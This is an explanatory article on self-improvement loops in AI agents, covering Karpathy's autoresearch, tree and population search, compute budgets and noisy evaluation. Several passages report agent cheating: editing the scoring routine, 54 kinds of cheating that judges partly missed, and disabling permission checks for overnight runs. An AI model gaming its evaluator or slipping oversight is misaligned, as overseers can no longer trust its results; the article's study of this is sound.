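# Self-improvement loops in AI agents and the limits that compute sets

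## What a self-improvement loop is and what it runs on

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions, such as editing files and running code, and see the results. In a self-improvement loop, an agent repeatedly changes an AI system's code, a test scores the new version, and the agent keeps the change if the score improves. Each round builds on the changes kept so far. The code may be the script that trains a model, the low-level software that AI chips run, or the agent's own program. Agents can now run such loops for days without human help.

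The *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, reports that agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and says it may create a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, and the research in turn yields better AI systems. The institute worries, among other things, that new capabilities might arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and build safeguards. How seriously to take that possibility depends on what the loops achieve and what the supply of computing power, or compute, allows them to do.

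### A loop on a single chip

A small public example is *autoresearch*, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) in which an agent works overnight on a small language model. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the whole model and its training procedure, but must leave alone `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and the scoring routine. A person writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English in a third file, `program.md`.

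The agent starts by editing `train.py`, perhaps to make the model deeper or to change how fast it learns. A single GPU, a type of chip that does much of the world's AI computation, then trains the model for five minutes. The scoring routine measures the model's error on text it did not train on. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of that text using the model's predictions, and better predictions need fewer bits. If the old script scored 1.00 and the edited one scores 0.99, the agent keeps the edit and starts its next attempt from there. If the edited script scored 1.01 instead, the agent would discard the edit and return to the old script. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

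The five-minute limit saves time and also keeps any two versions comparable. An edit that doubles the size of the model gets no extra minutes to train it, so the larger model has to improve the score within the same five minutes. But the loop finds the best script only for the machine it runs on. Someone with a slower chip gets different scores and quite possibly a different best script.

Most of the field's vocabulary fits this example. Each edited version of the script is a candidate, and the best version so far is the incumbent. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, here the routine in `prepare.py` together with its text. The harness is the code around the model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the harness to distinguish an agent from a model. A bare model that answers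 once becomes an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory. The survey also defines "better" relative to the evaluator. Karpathy therefore doesn't let the agent edit `prepare.py`, because it could then lower the error by changing how the routine computes it.

### What a loop can improve

In Karpathy's example, the agent improves code outside itself. The agent, a coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, does not change overnight. Chip software and mathematical algorithms are also outside the agent, even when its makers later use them.

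A loop can also modify the agent's harness. The agent might give itself a better tool for searching files, a new way of summarising a long session, or a second pass in which it reviews its own work. The model does not change, but every later task runs through the modified harness.

At the deepest level, a loop can change the model itself, either by updating its weights (the numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned) or by creating an entirely new model to succeed it. The loop may generate training data, design the rewards that shape the model's behaviour, or work out how to build the successor. Changing the weights normally requires a training run, which for a large model takes far more compute than editing a file.

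Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, put the distinction into symbols. They write the agent at round $t$ as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ covers memory, skills, tools and context, $H_t$ covers the harness and the organisation of the work, and $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights. (In the broader usage of Chen and colleagues, the harness takes in most of $S_t$ as well.) The agent's work on a task yields a separate object, $z_t$, the software it produced. After each round some procedure proposes a changed agent $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$. If the proposal passes, $A_{t+1} = \tilde{A}_{t+1}$; if it fails, $A_{t+1} = A_t$ and the old agent carries on.

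On this account, a better $z_t$ is no evidence of a better agent. Zhou and colleagues apply the rule even to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, and class its search over candidate programs as task solving. They count an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps a change to itself, uses that change in later work, and does that work better because of it.

### When improvement is recursive

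Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain makes the system better at finding the next one. An agent can accumulate many gains without getting better at finding them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a measurable definition. A system achieves a positive "recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that is better at improving, meaning that the successor either needs less work to make a next improvement of similar size or makes a larger one with the same resources and the same information about the task. These gains have to continue beyond a single step, along a sequence of systems that each help produce the next.

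Karpathy's loop, taken alone, fails this test. After a hundred experiments the script is better, but the agent that proposes the next edit has the same model and harness, plus a longer log of what worked and what didn't. The improved script also doesn't let the agent run more experiments in the same time, because each run lasts five minutes regardless of what the script contains.

Code outside the agent can still become part of a recursive process if improving it helps agents make further improvements. Engineers might use a better training recipe for the next large model, and that model might propose better edits. Faster chip software might let the same chips run more agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that recursion can run through a system of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers rather than one AI rewriting itself, as long as the improvements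 from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

A change to the harness feeds back into the loop more directly, since the changed agent can make the next change itself. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does so more skilfully. A new search tool, for example, might help an agent repair web applications without helping it redesign agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes a suitable control, a version of the system in which the part that proposes changes is kept fixed. If the full system does no better than this version, revising the proposing part has added nothing.

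None of the three targets is inherently recursive. Outside code needs a way to feed back into the agent. A new harness or model already has one, but it must also be better at making improvements. This applies even to a successor model, which seems like the clearest case because the model proposes the improvements. A successor that writes better prose but no better code may not help the search for its own successor.

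Other writers use the term differently, so their claims are easy to mix up. AISI reports that "recursive self-improvement" often means the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. That definition depends on who does the work. Karpathy's loop runs while its owner sleeps but is not recursive in the sense used here, and a company might be recursive even if people approve every step. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from an open-ended kind in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind, usually with a person auditing the outcome.

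Recursion does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system of an AI developer. The model includes the boost that better AI gives to later research, the delay before that boost arrives, and "frontier hardness", the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as capability advances. Human review or a shortage of capacity for experiments can reduce the boost. Researchers disagree about whether what remains is enough for runaway progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), for example, think it could be, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. The evidence so far is modest. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive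 Self-Improvement in AI* (a different survey from the one by Chen and colleagues with the same main title), find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### From proof to testing

The idea dates back to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, using principles that Good did not try to guess.

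If we accept the definition, the first step of the argument follows. People built the machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can improve on their work. The argument leaves open how large the improvement would be, how long it would take, what resources it would use, and whether the tenth step would be as easy as the first. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in work from 2001 onwards, with the more precise notion of a "seed AI", whose improvements increase its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks.

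The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-improvement an exact form. A Gödel machine starts with a program $p$ that has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program $p$ itself, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility at time $t$ is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at time $T$:

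$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite of $p$ and a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only if it finds a proof that rewriting now yields higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is. An unchanged machine would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than waiting for one. Schmidhuber shows that an accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. A rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, so the machine can improve how it searches for improvements.

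Because a Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, it misses some good ones. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine cannot make a rewrite whose value is one of those statements. Schmidhuber adds a more practical limit, which is that a real machine cannot benefit from an improvement unless it can prove the improvement useful within its time and memory. Limited compute was thus a theoretical constraint on self-improvement long before anyone had a working system.

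In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help, which they argue is impossible in practice for real AI systems. Even a seemingly useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. Their agents rewrite their own code, and a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic scoring, replaces the proof.

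Relying on tests instead of proofs makes self-improvement feasible but the guarantee much weaker, because a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, whereas a proof would have covered every future that the axioms describe. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself, on the grounds that self-modification is a coding task. The field nonetheless now relies on testing, and on a growing scale. In the core sample of Chen and colleagues, new papers on self-improvement rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

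### What a loop spends its compute on

A self-improvement loop uses three kinds of compute. Agent compute runs the model that proposes and judges changes. Experiment compute tests and scores those changes. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that people will use. Agent compute and experiment compute together make up R&D compute, which is the compute needed to find an improvement rather than to use it.

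In Karpathy's setup, the agent is a commercial model that normally runs on its maker's servers, and the experiments run on the owner's GPU. Training compute is zero unless somebody uses the winning script to train a full-sized model.

One of them can be scarce while another is plentiful. Suppose each run takes five minutes on one GPU and the agent needs one minute to think between runs. A cycle then takes six minutes, and the loop completes ten an hour. An infinitely fast agent would raise that to at most twelve, a gain of 20 percent, while a second GPU with a second agent to keep it busy would double it to twenty. Extra agent compute could still help by making each proposal better. But if a candidate takes only two seconds to test, the GPU sits idle while the agent thinks, and the agent's speed and price limit the loop.

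A project can have enough compute to run agents and experiments but not enough to train models. Zhang and colleagues say that their agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train new models. They left this out because training is so computationally intensive, and improved the harness around a frozen model instead. Experiment compute was still a constraint. Running the full benchmarks on every new agent was expensive, so they first tested each one on ten tasks and gave only the more promising ones a longer test. Experiments in this kind of loop consist largely of running a language model on tasks, so agent compute and experiment compute are used for much the same thing.

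Eth and Davidson likewise treat the compute needed to discover better algorithms and the time needed to train new systems as separate obstacles to runaway progress. A developer could have plenty of capacity for small experiments and still wait months for a large training run to finish. It could also have enough chips for one enormous run but very little left for research until that run ends. Within a single company, the separation depends partly on how the company chooses to divide its accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI), because agents, experiments and training runs can often use the same ones, and an accelerator in use for one is unavailable for the others.

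## How one cycle works: propose, run, repair, keep or discard

A cycle begins with reading. In autoresearch, the agent reads Karpathy's instructions, the current training script and the log of earlier experiments. AlphaEvolve's harness selects what its models read. The prompt contains the program to change, several earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

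The agent then proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve's models usually write edits as pairs of text blocks. In each pair, one block holds the exact lines to find and the other holds their replacement, and the harness makes the substitution. Rewriting the whole file would be slow for a program of several hundred lines and would make accidental changes more likely. In one example, the first pair adds layers to an image classifier and the second changes the algorithm that adjusts its weights.

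Next the harness runs the edited code in a sandbox, which limits the files and machines the code can reach, because code from a language model might delete something important. The code might also never finish, so the harness normally sets a time limit. Karpathy advises users to disable the coding assistant's permission checks, because an agent that stops to ask before each command can't work overnight, but this makes the sandbox more important.

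Many candidates crash. When a Python program fails, it prints the type of error and the line where it happened. The harness passes this message to the model, which tries to repair the code. Typical faults are broken imports and arrays of the wrong shape. How often the loop needs repairs depends heavily on the model. In tests for *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, failed to write valid code in 87 to 94 percent of trials when it could edit the training script freely.

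If the code runs to the end, the harness still has to find the score in the output. For autoresearch, the developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching computing jobs, wrote a short script that checks whether the program exited with an error and, if not, looks in the log for the line that starts with `val_bpb:`. Other harnesses use a model for this step. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate reviewer, a single model call that reads the output and extracts a score and any useful feedback. A reviewer can handle output in an unexpected format, but it can also misread a number, which the script will not do.

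Finally, the loop keeps the edit or throws it away. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, autoresearch does this with Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. The whole cycle fits in a few lines:

```
incumbent  = starting code
best_score = score of incumbent
notes      = empty list

while budget remains:
    candidate = agent edits incumbent, using task and notes
    result    = run candidate in sandbox, with time limit

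    repeat up to 3 times while result is an error:
        candidate = agent repairs candidate, using error text
        result    = run candidate in sandbox, with time limit

    if result is an error:
        add the error to notes
    else:
        score = read score from result
        add the edit and its score to notes
        if score is better than best_score:
            incumbent  = candidate
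            best_score = score

return incumbent
```

The limit of three repairs is arbitrary, but without one a loop could run all night on a single broken idea. The comparison near the end doesn't account for chance, although a small gain in score may be luck.

### One incumbent, a tree or a population

The pseudocode always edits the incumbent. Computer scientists call this greedy search, or hill climbing, because the search accepts only improvements. It needs almost no bookkeeping, yet it is a little safer than the simplest alternative, in which an agent keeps refining its latest version and hands over whatever it has at the end. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that both methods follow a single chain of edits, but autoresearch keeps the best candidate found so far.

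AIDE, a research agent from the company Weco AI, keeps every candidate in a tree. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, write step $n$ as

$$s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n).$$

Here $s$ is the script the agent will work from, and $T$ is the tree of all scripts so far with their scores. $\Sigma$ summarises the tree, $f$ stands for the model writing a new script $s_n$, and $h$ is the evaluator, which returns the score $v_n$. AIDE adds the new script to the tree, then uses a fixed rule, the search policy $\pi$, to choose the script to work from next.

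The policy chooses among three operations. "Draft" writes a solution from scratch, "debug" repairs a script that crashed, and "improve" makes one change to a script that works. AIDE starts with several drafts so it has different approaches to compare. It then debugs broken scripts, up to a set number of attempts along any branch, and otherwise improves the best working one. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a setup with thirty scripts in all, five of them drafts, where the harness chooses at random between debugging and improving.

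Suppose the five drafts for a prediction task include a decision-tree model that scores 0.81, a neural network that scores 0.78, and a script that crashes. If AIDE repairs the crashed script and it then scores 0.84, the next improvement will start from that script. Autoresearch doesn't write several competing solutions from scratch before choosing one.

This structure made a large difference with older models. Jiang and colleagues cite results from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, for three agents that all used GPT-4o. AIDE earned a medal in 8.7 percent of the competitions, the general-purpose agent OpenHands in 4.4 percent, and an agent called MLAB in 0.8 percent.

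AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs in a database. The harness draws a parent program from it, along with a few others as "inspirations". The parent need not be the best program so far. A model proposes changes to the parent, the evaluator scores the resulting child, and the harness adds the child and its score to the database. A fast model supplies many proposals, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones. To save experiment compute, the evaluator can run easy tests first and drop weak programs before running those that need more compute.

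The database has to stop copies of one good program from crowding out everything else. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older techniques, and *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a version of both for a similar system, DeepEvolve. The first, MAP-elites, sorts programs into a grid by their features. DeepEvolve's grid has three dimensions (performance, complexity, and difference from other programs), each divided into ten bins. Each prompt includes five programs as inspiration, always including the current best and sometimes others from neighbouring cells. The second splits the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and occasionally copies the best program on an island to its neighbours.

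This method can change a program a great deal through a long series of edits. In one case, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive mutations to a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, changing its optimiser, starting values and objective. The savings Google reported from AlphaEvolve came from the same search method.

### Why greedy search gets stuck

Suppose a training script scores 1.000 bits per byte. Widening only the model worsens the score to 1.010, and lowering only the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) worsens it to 1.004, but making both changes improves it to 0.985. A greedy loop that tries one change at a time rejects both and never reaches 0.985. The original script is a local optimum, meaning that any single change makes it worse.

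A language model can escape this trap by guessing that the two changes belong together and making both in one edit. AIDE limits this by allowing exactly one change per "improve" operation, so that the score shows what that change did. AIDE's tree also protects against local optima less than one might expect, because once the drafts exist, the agent improves only the best script. It doesn't improve the other branches unless a repaired script scores better.

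A less greedy policy would sometimes return to a branch that looks worse but has had few attempts. UCB1, a standard rule for this kind of choice, gives each branch $i$ the value

$$\bar{x}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

and picks the branch with the highest. The first term, $\bar{x}_i$, is the branch's mean score so far. In the second, $n_i$ counts the attempts on that branch, $N$ counts the attempts on all branches, and $c$ sets how much the search values exploration. The bonus shrinks as a branch gets more attempts and grows slowly while the branch waits.

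Take two branches whose scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Branch A has a mean of 0.80 after 20 attempts, and branch B has a mean of 0.70 after only 4. So $N = 24$ and $\ln N \approx 3.18$. With $c = 0.5$, the values are

$$A:\ 0.80 + 0.5\sqrt{3.18/20} \approx 1.00, \qquad B:\ 0.70 + 0.5\sqrt{3.18/4} \approx 1.15.$$

The rule picks B, whereas a greedy search would stay with A. If B's mean remains at 0.70, the search returns to A after six more attempts on B. With $c = 0.1$, the values are 0.84 for A and 0.79 for B, so the rule picks A immediately. The right $c$ depends on the scale of the scores, so harnesses often rescale them first.

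UCT, which applies UCB1 to a tree, did badly in a controlled test, although it sounds like a clear advance on hill climbing. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks with the same model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments, so that only the search strategy differed. The AI Scientist v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, came first with a mean improvement of 0.193 on a normalised scale, and Autoresearch scored 0.192. AIDE and OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, finished in the middle. AIRA, the agent that uses UCT, ranked last.

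One possible reason is that UCB1 was designed for a different goal. It is meant to maximize the total reward over all attempts, as a gambler would when choosing between slot machines, so it scores a branch by its mean. A self-improvement loop needs only one excellent candidate, even if the rest of the branch is poor. With a hundred experiments, each branch also gets few attempts once the tree has grown.

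Zou and colleagues explain the near tie at the top by noting that Autoresearch did well on tasks where small edits often helped but stalled where most edits failed. They then built an agent that starts with greedy search and opens several branches when progress stops, and it beat all six other agents. Greedy search is therefore a good way to start, but it is hard to know when to switch to branching.

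The difficulty grows with the length of the run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave eight copies of one agent the same programming-contest problem. Their best scores levelled off at different values between 68.3 and 100.0, and a lot of extra compute did not close the gaps. The researchers then had a language model judge which of the agents' programs took similar approaches, and used the judgements to map the programs. Each agent mostly stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers call an "idea basin", and kept refining the kind of solution it had found early.

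### What the agent remembers

The agent's memory may be part of the trouble. The simplest harness puts everything that has happened into each new prompt, including old code, error messages and the model's earlier reasoning. This gives the model the full history, but the model has to process it again at every step.

Suppose each cycle adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. By the hundredth cycle the prompt holds 200,000 tokens, and over the whole run the model has read

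$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 10.1 \text{ million tokens}.$$

If the harness instead keeps only the latest cycle in full and cuts each earlier one to a 100-token note, the hundredth prompt is about 12,000 tokens long. The total text the model must process falls by more than 90 percent, to roughly 0.7 million tokens. The full history would also eventually exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

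AIDE's summaries keep scores, important settings and debugging hints, and leave out the full logs. A list of past errors can also save experiment compute. In SkyPilot's run of autoresearch, models with ten or more layers all crashed or scored worse. Without a one-line note recording this, the agent might use another five minutes of GPU time to rediscover it.

Branches make memory harder to organise. *SpecBench* notes that an AIDE agent sees the path from the root of the tree to its current script but nothing from sibling branches. If the agent finds corrupt files in the dataset while working on one branch, it has to find them again on the others. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) calls this wasteful and recommends sharing facts that hold across the whole tree while keeping lessons about a particular approach in their own branch. It also finds that models often write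 nearly the same program repeatedly, so a new branch may not contain a new idea.

More memory can make an agent perform worse. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that agents given a history of failed attempts solve far fewer tasks than agents that start without one. A long record of one approach probably makes the model more likely to return to it. Shortening the record doesn't eliminate this tendency, since Cai and colleagues saw their agents stay in "idea basins", or groups of similar ideas, even though the harness regularly condensed the conversation.

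Their remedy was to delete the conversation and keep the files. Four agents start from scratch, and the best one continues. After a third of the budget, four new agents each receive a copy of its files and an empty chat history. They work separately for a while, then the best one continues alone. The procedure repeats after two thirds of the budget. Each of the twelve branches uses about 6 percent of the budget, so the nine discarded branches use more than half of it.

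The method helped on most tasks. Across 13 tasks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter independent runs. On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested the parts separately, clearing the chat alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and both together raised it to 0.71. The exception was a code-breaking task, on which a single uninterrupted run did best. The budgets count only the tokens that the model reads and writes, so the comparison holds agent compute equal but may not hold experiment compute equal.

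An agent might also carry lessons from one task to the next. In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) tested such a shared memory on six machine-learning tasks, with 40 attempts at each. In preliminary results, the memory helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on one and hurt performance on one. For example, after a slow data pipeline held back one image task, the memory led the agent to check the pipeline first on another.

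### How many experiments fit in a night

Karpathy expects 12 runs an hour, so one accelerator would complete 96 in an eight-hour night. SkyPilot's developers measured about a minute of overhead per run, which reduces the total to 80. Eight accelerators could complete 768 runs without the overhead, or 640 with it.

If the eight accelerators start each round together from the same incumbent, none of them can build on the others' results until the round ends. The night has 80 rounds, so those 640 runs can still produce at most 80 successive improvements, while one accelerator working for eight nights could produce up to 640. The extra accelerators let the agent try more alternatives before each step.

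In practice, some of the capacity goes to waste. SkyPilot's developers gave one agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. At ten runs an hour each, the GPUs could have completed 160 runs an hour, but the agent got about 90 results an hour. It submitted about 910 experiments and received about 700 valid results; the rest crashed or were still in the queue. At the same efficiency, eight GPUs would return about 360 results in an eight-hour night. *AIRA2* (2026), from Meta, describes a harness that gives each GPU new work as soon as it is free, without waiting for the others, and reports that the number of experiments then rises in proportion to the number of GPUs.

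Extra GPUs also changed how SkyPilot's agent searched. With 16 GPUs, it could test six model widths at once, see the trend and choose the best width, rather than try one idea after another as it would have had to on a single GPU. The developers estimate, from a simulation, that a single GPU would have needed about 72 hours to match the result.

The fixed time limit caused a problem because the GPUs differed in speed. Three were H200s and 13 were H100s, and each H200 completed about 9 percent more training steps in five minutes than an H100. The same script therefore scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on an H200, more than the 0.004 that the agent gained by widening the model. The agent noticed this without prompting and began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the best ones on the H200s.

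### What autoresearch found

Karpathy's best-known early run lasted two days and used a model with 12 layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. (One GPU can complete at most 576 five-minute runs in two days, so the agent must have had more than one GPU or ended many runs early.) According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with 24 layers and was surprised at how well they worked, since he had already tuned the project by hand. Training that model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, a reduction of 11 percent.

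Others soon got results too. *Autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes an agent that ran unattended for 24 hours, completed 198 experiments, kept 29 edits and lowered the model's error by 2.3 percent. SkyPilot's agent lowered the error by 2.9 percent, from 1.003 to 0.974. According to Kahn, Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments on an internal model. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because Lütke was optimising a different model on different data.

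Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, older methods that automatically search for good model designs and training settings. He replied that the older search for model designs was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

The evidence supports the critics more than that reply allows. In SkyPilot's run, about three quarters of the improvement came in the first 200 experiments, from adjustments to settings such as the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. The winning configuration that the developers published is a list of values for existing settings, which a conventional search could also have varied. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* compared the two approaches directly. Among the methods that relied purely on a language model, only an agent that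 edited the code could compete with the classical methods, and it did not beat the best of them. The agent used a fairly small model, with 27 billion weights. Its score had improved from 0.991 to 0.981 (lower is better) when this model replaced one with 0.8 billion, so a frontier model might do better still.

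## How a loop measures a change, and how the measurement fails

In SkyPilot's run of autoresearch, running a script on a faster GPU improved its score by more than widening the model did. When gains are this small, a loop depends on its evaluator as much as on the agent's ideas. A wrong score can make the loop discard a good change, or keep a useless one and build on it for the rest of the run.

### What the tools can detect

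Many loops score code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. A program can pass all of its unit tests and still fail in cases they don't cover. *SpecBench*, a benchmark from Weco AI that measures this problem, includes the case of a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, but it also accepted faulty programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The standard collection didn't catch this because it contains only valid programs.

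When the goal is speed, a benchmark script runs the candidate and times it. The result holds for the tested inputs and chip but may not hold for others. The script also doesn't show why the candidate is fast or slow, whereas a profiler breaks the running time down by part and cause. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip. A profiler identified what still slowed each group of kernels, such as threads that collide when they use the chip's shared memory. This gives an agent something specific to fix. A profiler doesn't check whether the output is correct, so the loop also needs a correctness test.

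Validation loss, the prediction error that autoresearch tries to lower, is measured on every word of the evaluation text, so it detects improvements too small to show up in a test with a few hundred questions. But a lower loss on web text doesn't guarantee that the model follows instructions better, or that the same change would help a model a hundred times larger.

Some qualities are hard to turn into a formula, such as whether a program solves the general problem or only the examples in the tests. For these, a harness can use a judge, a language model that reads the code or its output and gives a verdict. But *SpecBench* cites a collection of 517 agent runs with 54 kinds of cheating, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 percent of the cheats. It also cites a study in which judges detected cheating better than held-out tests did, so there is good reason to use both.

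### Scores or full traces

An execution trace is the record of a run, including the prompts, the model's answers, its tool calls and any errors. A trace can show why a candidate failed, but it doesn't rank candidates. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traces help.

The agent rewrote the harness around a frozen model that sorts texts into categories, for example by predicting a disease from a description of symptoms. It proposed 40 harnesses over 20 rounds. In every version of the experiment, the agent could read the code and scores of earlier candidates. One version added summaries that a language model wrote of what had happened, and another added the full traces.

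| What the agent could read | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With traces, even the median candidate beat the best candidate from the other two versions. Summaries barely changed the median, probably because they left out the details needed to explain a failure. On a different task, the agent's first two candidates each combined a structural repair with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent guessed that the new prompts had caused the drop, tested the repairs without them, and later found its best candidate by adding to the existing harness instead of rewriting it.

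One evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, so Lee and colleagues' harness stored them in files, and the agent searched for what it needed instead of having the whole history in its prompt. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that agents often do better after the harness clears their conversation, because Cai and colleagues kept the files too.

The best accuracy in the table, 56.7 percent, comes from the tasks that guided the search. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6 percent on test tasks that the agent never saw. The test tasks may have been harder, but some drop is normal when someone picks the best of many noisy scores.

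### Why the best score is usually too high

Running the same code twice rarely gives the same score. A training run starts from random weights and processes its data in a random order, and a language model's output is partly random. This variation is called seed noise, after the number (the seed) that starts a random-number generator.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs of the same setup. They ran twelve setups, combining three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings, ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Within a single setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained when they turned off deliberate randomness in the model's word choice, because the software that runs the model does not always round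 numbers the same way. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $n$ runs has a standard error of

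$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so halving the error takes four times as many runs. A comparison has noise on both sides. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two agents, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher must run each agent about $16(s/d)^2$ times. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical $s$ of 1.5 points, which means 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. On 500 problems, 36 runs of two agents come to 36,000 attempts. Many papers report gains of this size from one run of each agent.

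A loop makes the problem worse because it compares many candidates and keeps the winner. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes that have no effect, and the loop tests each one once with a noise of 1 point. On average, the best will look about 2.5 points better than the incumbent, so the loop records a false gain. With 10 useless changes the false gain would be about 1.5 points, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

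If the loop tests each change eight times, the noise falls to $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ points and the false gain to about 0.9, but the search takes 800 runs instead of 100. Testing every change once and then running only the winner eight more times takes 108 runs. The average of the eight new scores is an unbiased estimate because those scores played no part in choosing the winner. Here it would be close to zero, give or take 0.35. That average must exclude the winner's original score, which was high by luck.

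*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this effect the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the best of several noisy estimates should expect the result to fall short of the estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

In a greedy loop, the false gain also blocks later progress. After the 100 useless changes, the incumbent's recorded score is 2.5 points too high. A later change that truly adds 1 point will beat that score only if noise adds at least another 1.5 points, which happens about 7 percent of the time. Otherwise the loop rejects the change, and there appear to be no improvements left to find. Scoring the incumbent again from time to time would correct the inflated score.

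Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single mistaken acceptance of this kind can derail the rest of a search. One research agent that their system produced added a rule to guard against lucky scores, which penalised candidates for being far from the median of the top group. The rule never changed which candidate the agent picked, because the penalty left the scores in the same order.

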